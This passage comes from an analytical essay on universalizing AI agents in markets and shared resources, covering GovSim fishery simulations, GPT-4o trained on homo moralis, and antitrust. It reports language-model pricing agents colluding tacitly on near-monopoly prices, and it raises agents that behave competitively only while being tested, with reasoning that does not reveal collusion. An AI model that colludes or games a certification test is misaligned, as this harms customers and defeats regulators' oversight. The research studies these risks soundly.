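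Parfit applied the argument to other special obligations, including those we have to clients and to people we represent. In a commercial example of our own, ten AI travel agents book hotel rooms for ten owners. No rule forbids an agent from holding a second room in case plans change, then cancelling it. The flexibility is worth 3 to the agent's owner, but each extra booking costs each of the ten owners 1 because hotels raise their rates to recover the cost of cancellations.

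An agent that holds a second room gains 2 for its owner, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each owner gains 3, loses 10, and ends up 7 worse off than if none had. All the agents have been honest and loyal, and none has broken a rule.

A selfish person can dismiss this kind of result, because self-interest is only meant to guide each person toward what is best for that person. Parfit thinks a moral theory can't dismiss it so easily. Most people take morality to be about how we should all act, and loyalty gives a bad answer to that question here, even by its own standard of how well the owners do.

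His revision is that agents should stop giving priority to their own people in such cases if enough others will do so too. In the hotel case, four agents are enough, because if four hold back and six don't, the four owners lose 6 each instead of 7. Heath's rule is stricter, since it tells every agent not to exploit the gap whatever the rest do. If only one agent holds back, its owner loses 9 instead of 7. Heath allows that competitive pressure may excuse a firm that gives in, though he doesn't think it makes giving in right.

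A defender of the fourth view would rather change the rules. A cancellation fee of more than 2 would end double-booking and leave all ten owners better off. An agent could support the fee and keep double-booking until it takes effect. This position is consistent, but it depends on someone being able to introduce the fee quickly. Software agents may find profitable gaps in the rules faster than hotels or regulators can close them.

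Parfit also noted that if people in these dilemmas can talk, then out of ordinary loyalty they should each promise to stop favouring their own people if the others do the same. This is plainly a good idea for the parents. But the two duopoly sellers' agents face a dilemma with the same structure, and by the same reasoning they should promise each other to charge 1.925. The parents' choice affects only the eight children and their families, whereas the sellers' promise would cost 100 customers a total of 38.8, and Applbaum's point about promises to wrong a third party applies to it.

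### Machines that cooperate first

In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) argues for the opposite default, that machines with different owners should try cooperation first when they share public spaces and consider alternatives only if problems arise. His examples are delivery robots that move into single file on a narrow pavement, cars that help each other find parking, and robots that help one that has broken down.

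Loke distinguishes "cooperate first" from Roemer's question, "what would I want all of us to do?" He uses a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each. If half a stag is worth more than a rabbit, the hunters go after the stag under either rule. If a rabbit is worth more, they still go after the stag under "cooperate first", but each goes after a rabbit under Roemer's question. So a machine can reason about what it would want everyone to do and conclude that they should all work separately.

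Loke admits that a cooperative machine may lose out if the other party does not cooperate. If the stag is worth 5 to each hunter when both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who goes alone, and a rabbit is worth 3, then hunting the stag has the higher expected value only if the chance of the other joining in is above 60%. Loke suggests certifying robots as cooperative before a city allows them on its streets, which could raise that chance. He also imagines robots downloading a city's cooperation rules when they arrive.

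On the fourth view, those downloaded rules are the best part of the proposal. A robot can keep to one side of the pavement, as the city requires, and still hurry for its owner. "Cooperate first" is a poor rule for setting prices, because competition between sellers protects customers. Loke doesn't claim otherwise, since his proposal concerns shared spaces and resources, not markets.

His supporters could say that the fourth view allows too much conflict. Rules can't cover every situation, and two robots that give way only when the rules require it can block a pavement for everyone. On Heath's account of sportsmanship, a good player competes hard until the whistle, then helps an opponent off the ground. Two delivery companies could similarly compete on price while their robots make way for each other. Cooperation would then be the default outside the contest, although somebody would have to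 decide what counts as part of it.

### Agreement, parallel prices and certification

Competition law draws one such line. It generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, so the sellers' promise to charge 1.925 would normally be illegal. If both arrive at 1.925 without agreeing, they are much harder to hold liable, even though their customers pay the same.

There are practical reasons for the difference. Matching prices are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because two selfish sellers with the same costs also charge the same price. A court also couldn't sensibly order a seller to ignore its rival's prices, since a seller has to look at them to undercut them.

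Shared software makes it harder to say what counts as an agreement. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes two American examples. In March 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice argued in a price-fixing case that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage's software let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their rents. These are enforcement agencies' positions, not court rulings, but they show that competitors may face legal trouble without ever speaking to each other.

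In the RealPage allegations, shared data connected the competitors. Two separately built agents that settle on a high price just by watching the market have no such connection. Sellers who independently buy copies of one AI model are somewhere in between, since they share a supplier but perhaps exchange no information. This is a serious gap in the fourth view, because an agent told only to compete "lawfully" could end up charging the monopoly price.

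In 2026, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues proposed in *Position* to close this gap by requiring AI models to pass a behavioural certification before they make market decisions. They argue that antitrust law misses tacit collusion because it depends on finding explicit agreements. They report that, in their experiments, telling models not to collude did not solve the problem and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it, which leaves testing what the agents do. Loke would certify that robots cooperate with one another, whereas Riemer and colleagues want assurance that rival firms' agents don't.

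Jain and Kiran suggest lighter measures, including simulations with differently worded prompts and disclosure of the prompts that firms give to pricing agents. The simulations resemble a certification test. Disclosure alone would do little if Riemer and colleagues are right that an innocent prompt can still lead to collusive prices.

Riemer and colleagues concede that an adequate test will be difficult to design. One part of it could be a simulation of the duopoly in which the agent's rival holds its price at 1.925. An agent that takes the rival's price as given will drop to about 1.66 and earn 41.2. One that stays at 1.925 earns 33.7, giving up 7.5 of its owner's profit, which makes sense mainly if it expects the rival to respond to a price cut. A regulator can calculate these figures in a simulation because it sets the costs and demand. In a real market it would have to estimate them, and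 a seller's honest mistakes could look like collusion.

The test would also need to include copies of the agent, since an agent that undercuts other agents may still match the prices of its own copies. It would have to run for many rounds, because some agents might cut prices at first and stop once they learn that rivals retaliate. It would also have to be hard to recognize as a test, or an agent could compete during it and behave differently afterwards.

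The advantage of certification over asking agents to universalize is that a competitive agent doesn't need its rivals to be virtuous. But each owner would earn more if no agent competed, so the owners are unlikely to all volunteer for the test.

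## Can an agent tell a shared resource from a cartel?

An agent that holds back because it wants all its competitors to hold back may be saving a fishery or running a cartel. If it imagines only others in its own role, it will hold back in both cases. It can avoid the cartel by imagining every party, provided it notices the buyers, or by competing within rules, provided somebody has written the right rule. The views therefore differ in how much an agent needs to know about its situation. The best-known experiments with universalizing AI agents can't settle this, because the agents are told that they share a lake.

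### Five fishers and one added sentence

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that Bharadwaj and colleagues later adapted for Kant-Q. Five agents, all running the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, a mayor announces what everyone took, and they discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the five take 10 tons each from a full lake, they leave 50, which grow back to 100 by the next month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

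Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to bring to a common pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water in a shared river.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, all now old. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. It succeeded in all five runs at the lake, but in only one at the pasture and two at the river. Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month.

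The researchers suspected that the models couldn't work out the consequences of greed, so they borrowed the idea of universalization from the fishing-hook experiments of Levine and colleagues. They added a sentence to each agent's memory, which for the lake was a warning that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F was the catch per fisher that the lake could replace, which is 10 tons when the lake is full.

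The sentence lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total harvest by 29 units, excluding two cases that had already lasted the full year. GPT-4o now lasted the year in all 15 runs. Other models improved unevenly. Claude-3 Haiku went from one month in every setting to 12 at the lake and 10.4 at the pasture, but only 2.2 at the river. Llama-3-70B went from one month to 12 at the lake and the river, but stayed at one month in the pasture. If these models had grasped a general principle, it would be odd that they could apply it in one setting but not in another with the same arithmetic.

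### What the sentence gives away

The added sentence identifies "everyone" as the five people fishing and specifies how much each can safely take, so a universalizing agent doesn't have to work out either. Nor does the agent have to ask whether "everyone" includes the people who eat the fish. In GovSim there is little reason to ask, because each fisher earns $1,000 a ton however much the group catches, so nobody pays more when the fishers hold back. The experiment shows that agents often fish more sensibly when told what overfishing by their group would do, but it doesn't test whether an agent can pick the right group.

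Much of the sentence's effect also seems to have come from the number F. Without the sentence, GPT-4o agents already avoided depleting the lake, but each caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons over the year. With it, each caught 117. The warning against overfishing therefore increased the catch, which makes sense if GPT-4o treated F as a target. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to choose a harvest without any discussion. The models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and those that did better on this test also tended to last longer in the simulation.

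*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern at the lake, though with only a few runs per model. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the universalization sentence and 12 with it, while GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted the year either way. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) varied how abstractly the prompt expressed universalization and also tried a veil of ignorance. Older models benefited a good deal from an explicit limit, and newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

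*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) confirms that the universalization prompt helps, but attributes most of the improvement to the number in the prompt, not to the principle. Across a wider range of reasoning prompts, those with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones. The study also finds that some small recent models can sustain the resource, which the small models of 2024 could not.

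So newer models probably need less help to find the safe limit for a fishery. This ability doesn't help them choose the right group, and it may make a wrong choice more harmful, since a model that can work out the best common catch can presumably also work out the best common price for a cartel.

The objection about the number doesn't apply to Kant-Q, because its agents learned the limit without being told it when they explored together. But the algorithm fixes the group in advance, and an agent cannot learn that anybody outside the group exists.

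Samoylenko studies the same problem with computing power instead of fish. Agents that run on the same limited hardware can each take as much as they like and slow everyone down, and some of them are prompted to reason in a Kantian way. Language models could do this, "with several qualifications", and in some cases the weaker models appeared more effective. Samoylenko's Kantian agents consider what would happen if "relevant others" followed the same rule. On a shared computer, these are fairly obviously the other agents using it, but in a market the difficulty is deciding who they are.

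### One payoff table, two situations

An example of our own shows why success at the lake doesn't carry over. Two players each choose a number q, and each earns q(120 − Q), where Q is the total of the two numbers. If both choose 40, each earns 1,600, and neither can do better by changing only its own number. If both choose 30, each earns 1,800. If one chooses 40 and the other 30, the first earns 2,000 and the second 1,500. If 30 and 40 are the only options, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a universalizing player will choose 30.

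Now suppose the players are fishers and q is the number of boats each sends out. Each boat catches 120 − Q fish, so adding boats reduces every boat's catch. Fish sell for $1 each no matter how many the two fishers catch, because their lake supplies a tiny part of a large market. Boats cost nothing to run.

Suppose instead that the players are the only two sellers of a product, and q is the number of units each puts on sale. Buyers pay 120 − Q dollars a unit, and production costs nothing.

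| | Both choose 40 | Both choose 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff, in either case | 1,600 | 1,800 | +200 |
| Fishery: fish landed | 3,200 | 3,600 | +400 |
| Fishery: price of a fish | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Market: units sold | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Market: price of a unit | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Market: buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 1,800 | −1,400 |
| Market: total surplus | 6,400 | 5,400 | −1,000 |

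In the fishery, restraint earns the fishers 400 more in total and provides more fish to eat. In the market, it also earns the sellers 400 more, but their buyers lose 1,400.

If both players are at 40 and one adds a single boat or unit, that player loses 1 and the other loses 40. In the fishery, those are 41 fish that nobody catches. In the market, the sellers lose 41 dollars, but the buyers gain 80.5 because they pay a lower price and get one more unit. So each seller's output hurts the other seller, just as each fisher's boats hurt the other fisher, but the sellers' loss is part of a larger gain for the buyers.

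A rule based only on the players' payoffs must give the same advice in both cases. This includes the simple Kantian equilibrium and homo moralis at any value of κ, as long as the agent imagines only the players. Asking whose choices are tied to the agent's own doesn't help either, because two copies of a program are as closely tied in a market as on a lake. The sellers could put a version of GovSim's sentence into their agents' memories. "If everyone sells more than 30 units, our profits will shrink" would be true, and an agent that had learned to act on the fishing version would have no obvious reason to ignore it.

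Much of what counts as success in GovSim would count as harm in a market. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from chatting, the agents overused the resource by 22%. When they could chat, they agreed on a limit per person in most conversations. In an example from Curvo and colleagues, whose group mixed two models, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini has caught 20 tons. Another, running on DeepSeek-V3, points out that the lake can't recover if they all increase their catches, and suggests 10 tons each. The first agent offers something like an apology and promises to stick to 10 if everyone else does. If the tons of fish were units of a product, this would be an agreement to restrict output.

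GovSim's robustness test would also mean something different in a market. The researchers added a newcomer to a group of four established agents and told it to expand its business and not to care whether any fish were left. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the runs that went well were those in which the others persuaded the newcomer to cooperate. In a market, a newcomer that ignores the established limit is a new competitor, and its customers would not want anyone to persuade it to comply.

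### What the agent has to know besides its payoff

The simplest remedy is to let the agent see prices and quantities separately. If restraint raises its income because there is more to sell at the same price, the agent is probably looking after a shared resource. If its income rises because there is less to sell at a higher price, it is probably in a cartel. A Kant-Q learner can't tell the two apart because it sees a single reward, but a pricing agent normally has both figures.

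The agent must also look far enough ahead. In the first month of a GovSim run, five greedy fishers can land all 100 tons, while five restrained ones land 50. In that month alone, the restrained fishers look like a cartel because they have halved the supply. Over the year, however, they land 600 tons, while the greedy fishers land only their original 100. To predict this, an agent has to know how the resource grows back, which it can't learn from its past sales.

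Both kinds of restraint can occur at the same lake. Suppose the fishers sell only to a nearby town, where the price is 3 − F/1,800 dollars when they land F fish. With 60 boats, they land 3,600 fish and sell them at $1 each. If they cut back to 30 boats, they land 2,700 and sell them at $1.50. Their income rises from $3,600 to $4,050, and the townspeople lose $1,575. Cutting from 80 boats to 60 gave the town more fish, but cutting from 60 to 30 gives it fewer. An agent that had learned only that restraint is good at this lake would keep cutting boats past the point where it should stop.

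Language models have one advantage over Kant-Q here: they can read a description of the situation. Curvo and colleagues tested how much the description matters by writing a scenario in which housemates must clear away rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet most of the models that had failed in the fishery lasted the full year in the house. Llama-2-13B's survival time rose from one month to 12. The agents also discussed taking turns with the rubbish, which they had never done with the fish.

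This is encouraging, because an agent would learn from a description that there are buyers. But whoever writes the prompt chooses the description. A landlord could tell its agent to "help keep the local rental market sustainable", and an agent that relies on the wording might keep flats empty, believing it was conserving something. A useful test would give agents the same payoffs in a story about a fishery and a story about a market, and check that they hold back only in the fishery. It should then retell the market story in the language of conservation.

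### Asking on behalf of outsiders

An agent that doesn't have all this information can still ask simple questions before joining in any restraint. We can't use GovSim to test how well they work, because it has no outsiders to ask about, but we can try them on the examples.

One question the agent can ask is "who loses from our restraint?" When fishers who sell at a fixed price send out fewer boats, nobody loses, since each of them ends up with more fish. When the two sellers hold back, their buyers lose. The question is useful because the agent has to look for the source of its gain. But finding that somebody outside the group loses can't be enough, because others outside it may gain. If GovSim's factory owners were real, people who buy widgets would probably pay more when the factories made fewer, and people who live downstream would have cleaner water. The simulation leaves out both groups,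 so an agent trained on it would learn nothing about how to weigh one group's loss against the other's gain.

The agent could then ask whether the people who lose from the restraint would agree to it. In our market, the sellers gain 400 from holding back and the buyers lose 1,400. Even if the sellers gave the buyers their entire gain, the buyers would still be 1,000 worse off, so no payment could satisfy both sides. The same is true in the town, where the fishers gain 450 and the townspeople lose 1,575. The agent can therefore judge consent with less guesswork, by estimating its customers' losses instead of imagining a conversation with them.

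However, the agent should ask this question only about outsiders to the restraint, not about everyone a competitive move hurts. If one seller puts 40 units on the market while its rival stays at 30, the rival earns 300 less than if both had stayed at 30, and would not agree to that. An agent that let its rivals veto competition would end up in the cartel the question was meant to prevent. Requiring every outsider to agree would still be too strict, because a fish trader who wants a glut this month and plans to retire next month would object to saving the lake.

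The last question is whether the agent could openly tell the people affected what it is doing. It is easy to tell a customer "We each catch 10 tons so that there will be fish next year," but hard to tell them "We each hold back 10 units so that you pay $60 instead of $40." Answering this question takes the least information of the three, because an agent can notice that it would rather hide its reason without knowing anything about demand.

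But sellers with enough power don't need to keep their limits secret. Oil-exporting countries publicly announce joint production cuts, and their customers pay the higher price anyway. Announcing a limit can also help competitors coordinate on it, so an agent is better off explaining its reasons to a regulator than publishing them. And a seller can always give a nicer reason than the real one. Being able to state a reason is therefore only weak evidence that a limit is justified, though an agent that can't state one has good grounds to stop.

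### Competitors who restrict output for the environment

The questions are hardest to apply when a limit on output both protects the environment and raises prices. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, by the economists Schinkel and Spiegel (2016), describes several real cases, most of them Dutch.

One case involves North Sea shrimp fishermen who had agreed to limit their catch. They argued on appeal in 2003 that the agreement promoted fishing methods that do less damage to the seabed, but they lost. The Dutch competition authority later welcomed plans for sustainable shrimp fishing but said that the fishermen didn't need an agreement among themselves to achieve it. In the United States, federal courts have found several fishermen's associations guilty of conspiring to restrain trade, and have held that conservation is no excuse. Agreeing to limit catches earns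 GovSim's agents top scores in the simulation, but might well get them into legal trouble in a real American port.

An agent could also ask the authority's question about the shrimp, which is whether the goal requires this much restraint, or any agreement at all. By that test, the fishers in the town example could cut back to 60 boats but not to 30. The question also guards against a weakness in GovSim's main measure, survival, which can be perfect even when agents catch very little. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' version of the fishery, one of the comparison algorithms kept the lake going for all 12 months by catching about 2 tons per agent in the whole year, which would have left almost nobody with any fish to eat.

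Other cases depend on which outsiders count. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling inefficient models. The case was fairly easy because the customers who lost the option of an inefficient machine also saved on electricity and water, and the makers still competed on price. Dutch energy companies later agreed to close five coal plants, which had about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The competition authority objected that electricity prices would rise and the benefits to Dutch consumers were too small to make up for it. Other companies would buy the emission permits that the plants no longer needed, so much of the carbon dioxide would enter the air anyway.

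Schinkel and Spiegel explain that the authority held to this even if the world's population as a whole would gain from the closures. An agent would reject the plan if it counted only electricity customers, but might accept it if it counted everybody. The companies could state their reason openly, as part of a national energy agreement, but the people paying might still disagree. The agent would also need to understand the market for emission permits to get the facts right, and it could easily overlook that market if its job was to sell electricity.

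The authority also objected when Dutch supermarkets agreed to replace ordinary chicken with meat from birds kept in better conditions. It accepted that customers were willing to pay something extra for this, but concluded that on balance they wouldn't benefit. Asking only whether buyers would consent leaves out the chickens, which had more at stake than anyone.

Schinkel and Spiegel show that competitors who agree to be greener can end up less green. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in making their products sustainable, and then how much to produce. Customers will pay more for a sustainable product. When the firms coordinate their investments but still compete in output, they invest less than if they had competed in both, and consumers are worse off.

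Suppose, for example, that before any investment, the most anyone would pay for a unit is 100 more than it costs to make. An investment that raises this amount by v costs the firm v²/2, and an extra unit from one firm lowers the other firm's price by half as much as it lowers its own. By our calculation, firms that choose v separately each pick 74.4, but they settle on 47.1 if they choose it together. Each firm's profit then rises from about 2,098 to 2,353, and consumer surplus falls from about 7,301 to 5,190. A firm goes green partly to win customers from its rival, and the agreement removes that incentive.

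Universalizing agents would get the same results. An agent that asked "how sustainable would I want both firms to be?" and judged the answer by its owner's profit would arrive at 47.1. Asking this moral-sounding question about the environment would lead it to make its product less green. It would make its product greener if each firm's investment helped the other enough, for example by improving the whole industry's reputation, which would then be something like a shared lake. With these numbers, coordinated firms invest more if each firm's investment raises what people will pay for the rival's product by more than a quarter as much as for its own.

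By contrast, firms invest more in a production cartel, where they choose their investments separately but collude on output. This is presumably because each customer they attract is worth more at cartel prices. Consumers can gain if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap, but they lose in a broad range of cases. Schinkel and Spiegel also consider an exemption that permits a cartel only if it leaves consumers no worse off. The firms then invest less than they would have without any cartel, so the exemption achieves nothing. Their model counts only the effects on consumers, and a greener product might also benefit people who never buy it. Still, the model gives an agent good reason to doubt a rival's proposal that they both restrict output for the sake of the planet.

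An agent sometimes cannot tell which situation it is in, and then it should compare the harm each mistake would do. In our two-player example, holding back in the market destroys 1,000 of surplus, while failing to hold back in the fishery loses 400. On those figures, the agent should hold back only if it is more than about 71% sure that it shares a resource. It needs much less certainty where the resource can collapse. Five greedy agents in GovSim can lose 500 of the year's 600 tons in the first month. An agent that sees such a danger can ask a public authority to set a limit, instead of agreeing on one with its competitors. The authority can check the state of the lake independently and is also accountable to the people who buy the fish.

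## What language-model agents do when they price, bid and bargain

In theory, an agent that imagines the wrong group acting as it does could fix prices with its rivals or give away its owner's money for nothing. Researchers have seen language models do both. But most of the models that colluded had not been told to universalize, and the only sellers in these studies that were trained to universalize charged less than those without that training.

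### A generous model that hardly universalizes

Before training a model towards the homo moralis formula, Lu and colleagues measured how a model behaves without that training. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three two-player games that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had run with 112 people. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In the trust game, the first player can hand over money that grows, and the second decides whether to return some of it. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the second can accept it or leave both with almost nothing. Players write a plan for both roles before chance assigns them one, so they choose behind a veil of ignorance.

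GPT-4o was much more generous than the human participants. It cooperated 97% of the time as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 30% for people, and returned the other player's cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31%. It also proposed an equal split in 96% of ultimatum games, compared with 51% for people.

One of the six prisoner's dilemmas suggests that this isn't the behaviour of an agent that asks "what if we both did this?" In that game, two cooperators get 45 points each and two defectors get 15 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. So two cooperators earn 90 points between them, but a cooperator and a defector earn 100. A player who universalizes without knowing its role should want both players to follow a plan in which one cooperates and the other defects, because each would then average 50. GPT-4o still returned cooperation 90% of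 the time. Each time, it gave up 45 points and the other player gained 35, a needless sacrifice that universalizing would have prevented.

Lu and colleagues summarized the choices by estimating κ and two other weights, which measure how much a player dislikes being behind (envy) and being ahead (guilt).

| | κ | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
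| GPT-4o trained to be self-interested | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o trained on homo moralis | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

On these estimates, GPT-4o's generosity looks more like reluctance to come out ahead than like universalization. Lu and colleagues warn that the weights summarize the model's behaviour but don't show how it reaches its decisions. Since GPT-4o hardly changed its choices when the payoffs changed, it may simply have a habit of cooperating.

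People don't universalize much in these games either. We calculate that two sellers in our duopoly would charge about 1.51 if they imagined only each other and had the human κ of 0.10, compared with 1.473 if they were selfish.

Asking GPT-4o to universalize made little difference. When Lu and colleagues told it to consider whether an action would lead to good outcomes if the other participant acted the same way, it cooperated 99% of the time as first mover. It also returned cooperation 98% of the time in the game where universalizing counts against mutual cooperation, so it seems to have treated the instruction as a request to be nice. When told instead to be purely self-interested, it cooperated less often as first mover (66%) but always returned the other player's cooperation, which a self-interested player would never do.

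### Learning the formula from 400 games

Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with worked solutions. For the self-interested version, the solutions maximized the player's own expected points. For the moral version, they maximized the homo moralis formula with κ = 0.5.

The moral training worked quite well in the prisoner's dilemma. The moral version cooperated in most games, but in the game with the 45-point reward it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. In a variant without the cues about the agent's identity, it always defected when it moved first and always cooperated with a defector when it moved second. Two players who follow this plan always earn 100 points between them. By our calculation, it is narrowly the best plan at κ = 0.5, given the beliefs about other players that the training assumed.

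A language model can learn to universalize over a pair of players. But each training game affects only those two players, so the examples include no outsiders. An agent could learn these examples perfectly and still not know whether "both players" in a market means two sellers or a seller and a buyer.

The training also carried over poorly to the other games. In the least generous version of the ultimatum game, the second player is offered 15 points out of 100, and both players get 10 if it refuses. The self-interested version refused every time, which earned it 5 points fewer than accepting would have, and the moral version refused 98% of the time. People accepted 81% of these offers. One possible cause is that in the training games, a self-interested second player should always choose "east" after the first player chooses "right", and in the ultimatum game "east" means refusing. This can't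 be the whole explanation, because the self-interested version always accepted the most generous of the unequal offers.

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers when this saves more lives. The moral version rated its willingness to buy such a car at about 66 out of 100 with a family member on board and 67 with a coworker, while the self-interested version gave ratings of 20 and 87.5. Lu and colleagues take the moral version's similar ratings as a sign that it treats everyone alike, but the untrained model's ratings, 66 and 71, were nearly as close. The self-interested version also rated its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers at zero with a family member on board, which is odd for an agent meant to act in its own interest.

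### The moral sellers charged less

For the pricing test, Lu and colleagues used the logit duopoly from our examples, where the selfish price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They took the setup and two prompts from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, they see up to 100 rounds of past results and the notes they wrote for themselves in the previous round. Both prompts tell the agent to maximize long-run profit. One adds that it should avoid anything that undermines profitability, while the other encourages risky experiments and states that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Neither prompt mentions morality or imagining what others do.

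The table gives the average prices over the last 20 rounds that Lu and colleagues report for pairs of identical agents. The third column is our calculation of what two sellers with the estimated κ would charge if they played once and imagined only each other.

| Both sellers | Estimated κ | Price implied by κ | Price with the profit prompt | Price with the competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
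| Untrained | 0.05 | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 0.17 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 0.41 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The formula implies that the moral sellers should charge the most and the untrained ones the least, but the order was reversed under both prompts. At a κ of 0.5, which Lu and colleagues were aiming for, the formula gives a price of 1.71, and the moral sellers charged less than that under both prompts.

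Customers did better with the moral sellers. If both sellers charge the average price, consumer surplus under the profit prompt is about 56 with moral sellers and 39 with untrained ones, while joint profit is about 57 instead of 66. With the competitive prompt, the moral sellers charged slightly less than the ordinary competitive price. That would cost the two owners a small amount, about 3.2 between them, and give customers about 3.5.

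Lu and colleagues' profit benchmarks, 44.6 for competition and 67.5 for monopoly, are totals for both firms, though the paper describes them as profits per agent. Fish and colleagues give the correct figures for one firm, 22.29 and 33.75. Comparing one seller's profit with 44.6 would make an ordinary competitor appear to sacrifice about half its profit.

### Why the prices may have been low

Lu and colleagues suggest that the moral agents' low prices fit a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalized. This explanation makes sense only if the agents considered customers, because two sellers who considered only each other would want both prices to rise. But the training defined the moral payoff as the result when both players adopt the same strategy.

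One number does seem to support the idea that the agents included customers. With the competitive prompt, the moral sellers charged 1.436, and the formula gives 1.435 if sellers imagine every role at κ = 0.5. But with the profit prompt they charged 1.64, close to the 1.66 that their estimated κ implies if they imagine only sellers. Two numbers are too few to show that changing the prompt changed whom the agents imagined. The competitive prompt mentions customers only as a source of sales. Neither prompt describes how demand depends on price, so the agents had no direct way to calculate what would happen if both sellers charged the same amount.

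Guilt is another possible explanation, because the moral version still had a guilt weight of 0.44 even though its training examples assumed none. But the effect of guilt on prices depends on whom it concerns. A seller that dislikes earning more than its rival will hesitate to undercut, which keeps prices up. We calculate that two sellers with the moral version's estimated weights could settle on any price from about 1.66 to the monopoly price if their guilt concerned only each other. Guilt about customers would lower prices, but we can't tell from two-player games whether the model's guilt would extend to them. The untrained model had the highest guilt weight and charged the most.

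The most likely explanation is that the training changed how the model sets prices without teaching it to apply the formula there. The training could carry over badly even to the ultimatum games, which are short and have stated payoffs like the prisoner's dilemmas, and pricing is much less like those dilemmas. The pricing agents also play for 300 rounds, so even selfish sellers can keep prices high if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. The formula for a single round doesn't include the threat of retaliation.

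Chance may also account for some of the result. Lu and colleagues ran each pairing only three times per prompt, so each average of 60 prices came from three runs, and prices within a run depend on one another. The moral agents tended to settle on a price and stick to it, so their average depends heavily on where three pairs happened to settle. Prompt wording had a larger effect than the moral training. Switching prompts changed average prices by between 0.20 and 0.31, while the moral and self-interested sellers differed by 0.09 with one prompt and 0.04 with the other.

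### A moral seller against a self-interested one

The results are closer to the theory when Lu and colleagues pair a moral seller with a self-interested one. The moral seller charged slightly more than its rival under both prompts, as the formula predicts. The prices were 1.68 and 1.66 with the profit prompt, and 1.49 and 1.48 with the competitive prompt.

The formula, however, predicts a much larger gap. By our calculation, a seller with κ = 0.5 who plays once against a selfish one would charge about 1.69 and earn 23.6, while its rival would charge 1.57 and earn 31.8. At the average prices under the profit prompt, the moral seller would earn about 28.5 and its rival 30.5. In both cases, the moral seller's owner earns less than the rival but more than the 22.3 of ordinary competition, and customers pay for both owners' gains.

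Lu and colleagues think the moral seller's reluctance to change its price helped the self-interested seller keep its own price high. This seems plausible, but they ran the pairing only two or three times (the paper gives both numbers).

These experiments don't show that universalizing makes sellers collude or that it protects customers. The moral sellers still charged well above the competitive price when the prompt stressed profit.

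### Collusion from fear of a price war

Agents don't need any moral training to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues showed this with GPT-4, which they ran 21 times with each of two prompts. They told each agent to maximize its owner's long-run profit, let it communicate only through prices, and didn't tell it that its competitor was a computer program. Prices still rose above the competitive level with both prompts. With the profit prompt, the agents earned close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would.

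Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans the agents wrote for later rounds. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with one of them. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the price by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that can't easily explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

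The three sentences Fish and colleagues used to raise prices are about protecting profit. One recommends avoiding large cuts in "our price", where "our" seems to mean the agent and its owner. None mentions what would happen if both sellers charged the same, or what would be fair to the other seller or to customers. An agent that reasons this way keeps its price high because it expects its rival to respond to a cut, which is ordinary strategic thinking. A universalizing seller would keep its price high even if it expected no response.

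The agents' behaviour supports this reading. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit prompt with one given the competitive prompt, the profit-prompt agent charged less than it did against a rival with the same prompt. So it adjusted to its opponent, whereas a fully Kantian seller would have stayed at 1.925. The profit-prompt agent still charged more than its rival and earned less. Something like the problem of partial compliance can therefore arise without any universalizing, although both sellers earned more than they would have under competition.

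This collusion persisted under several changes to the setup. Prices stayed high when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. Fish and colleagues also told agents that early profits were preferable to later ones, which should make a price cut more tempting. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the competitive prompt, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. The researchers suggest that telling the agents to care less about the future may have made them think about it more.

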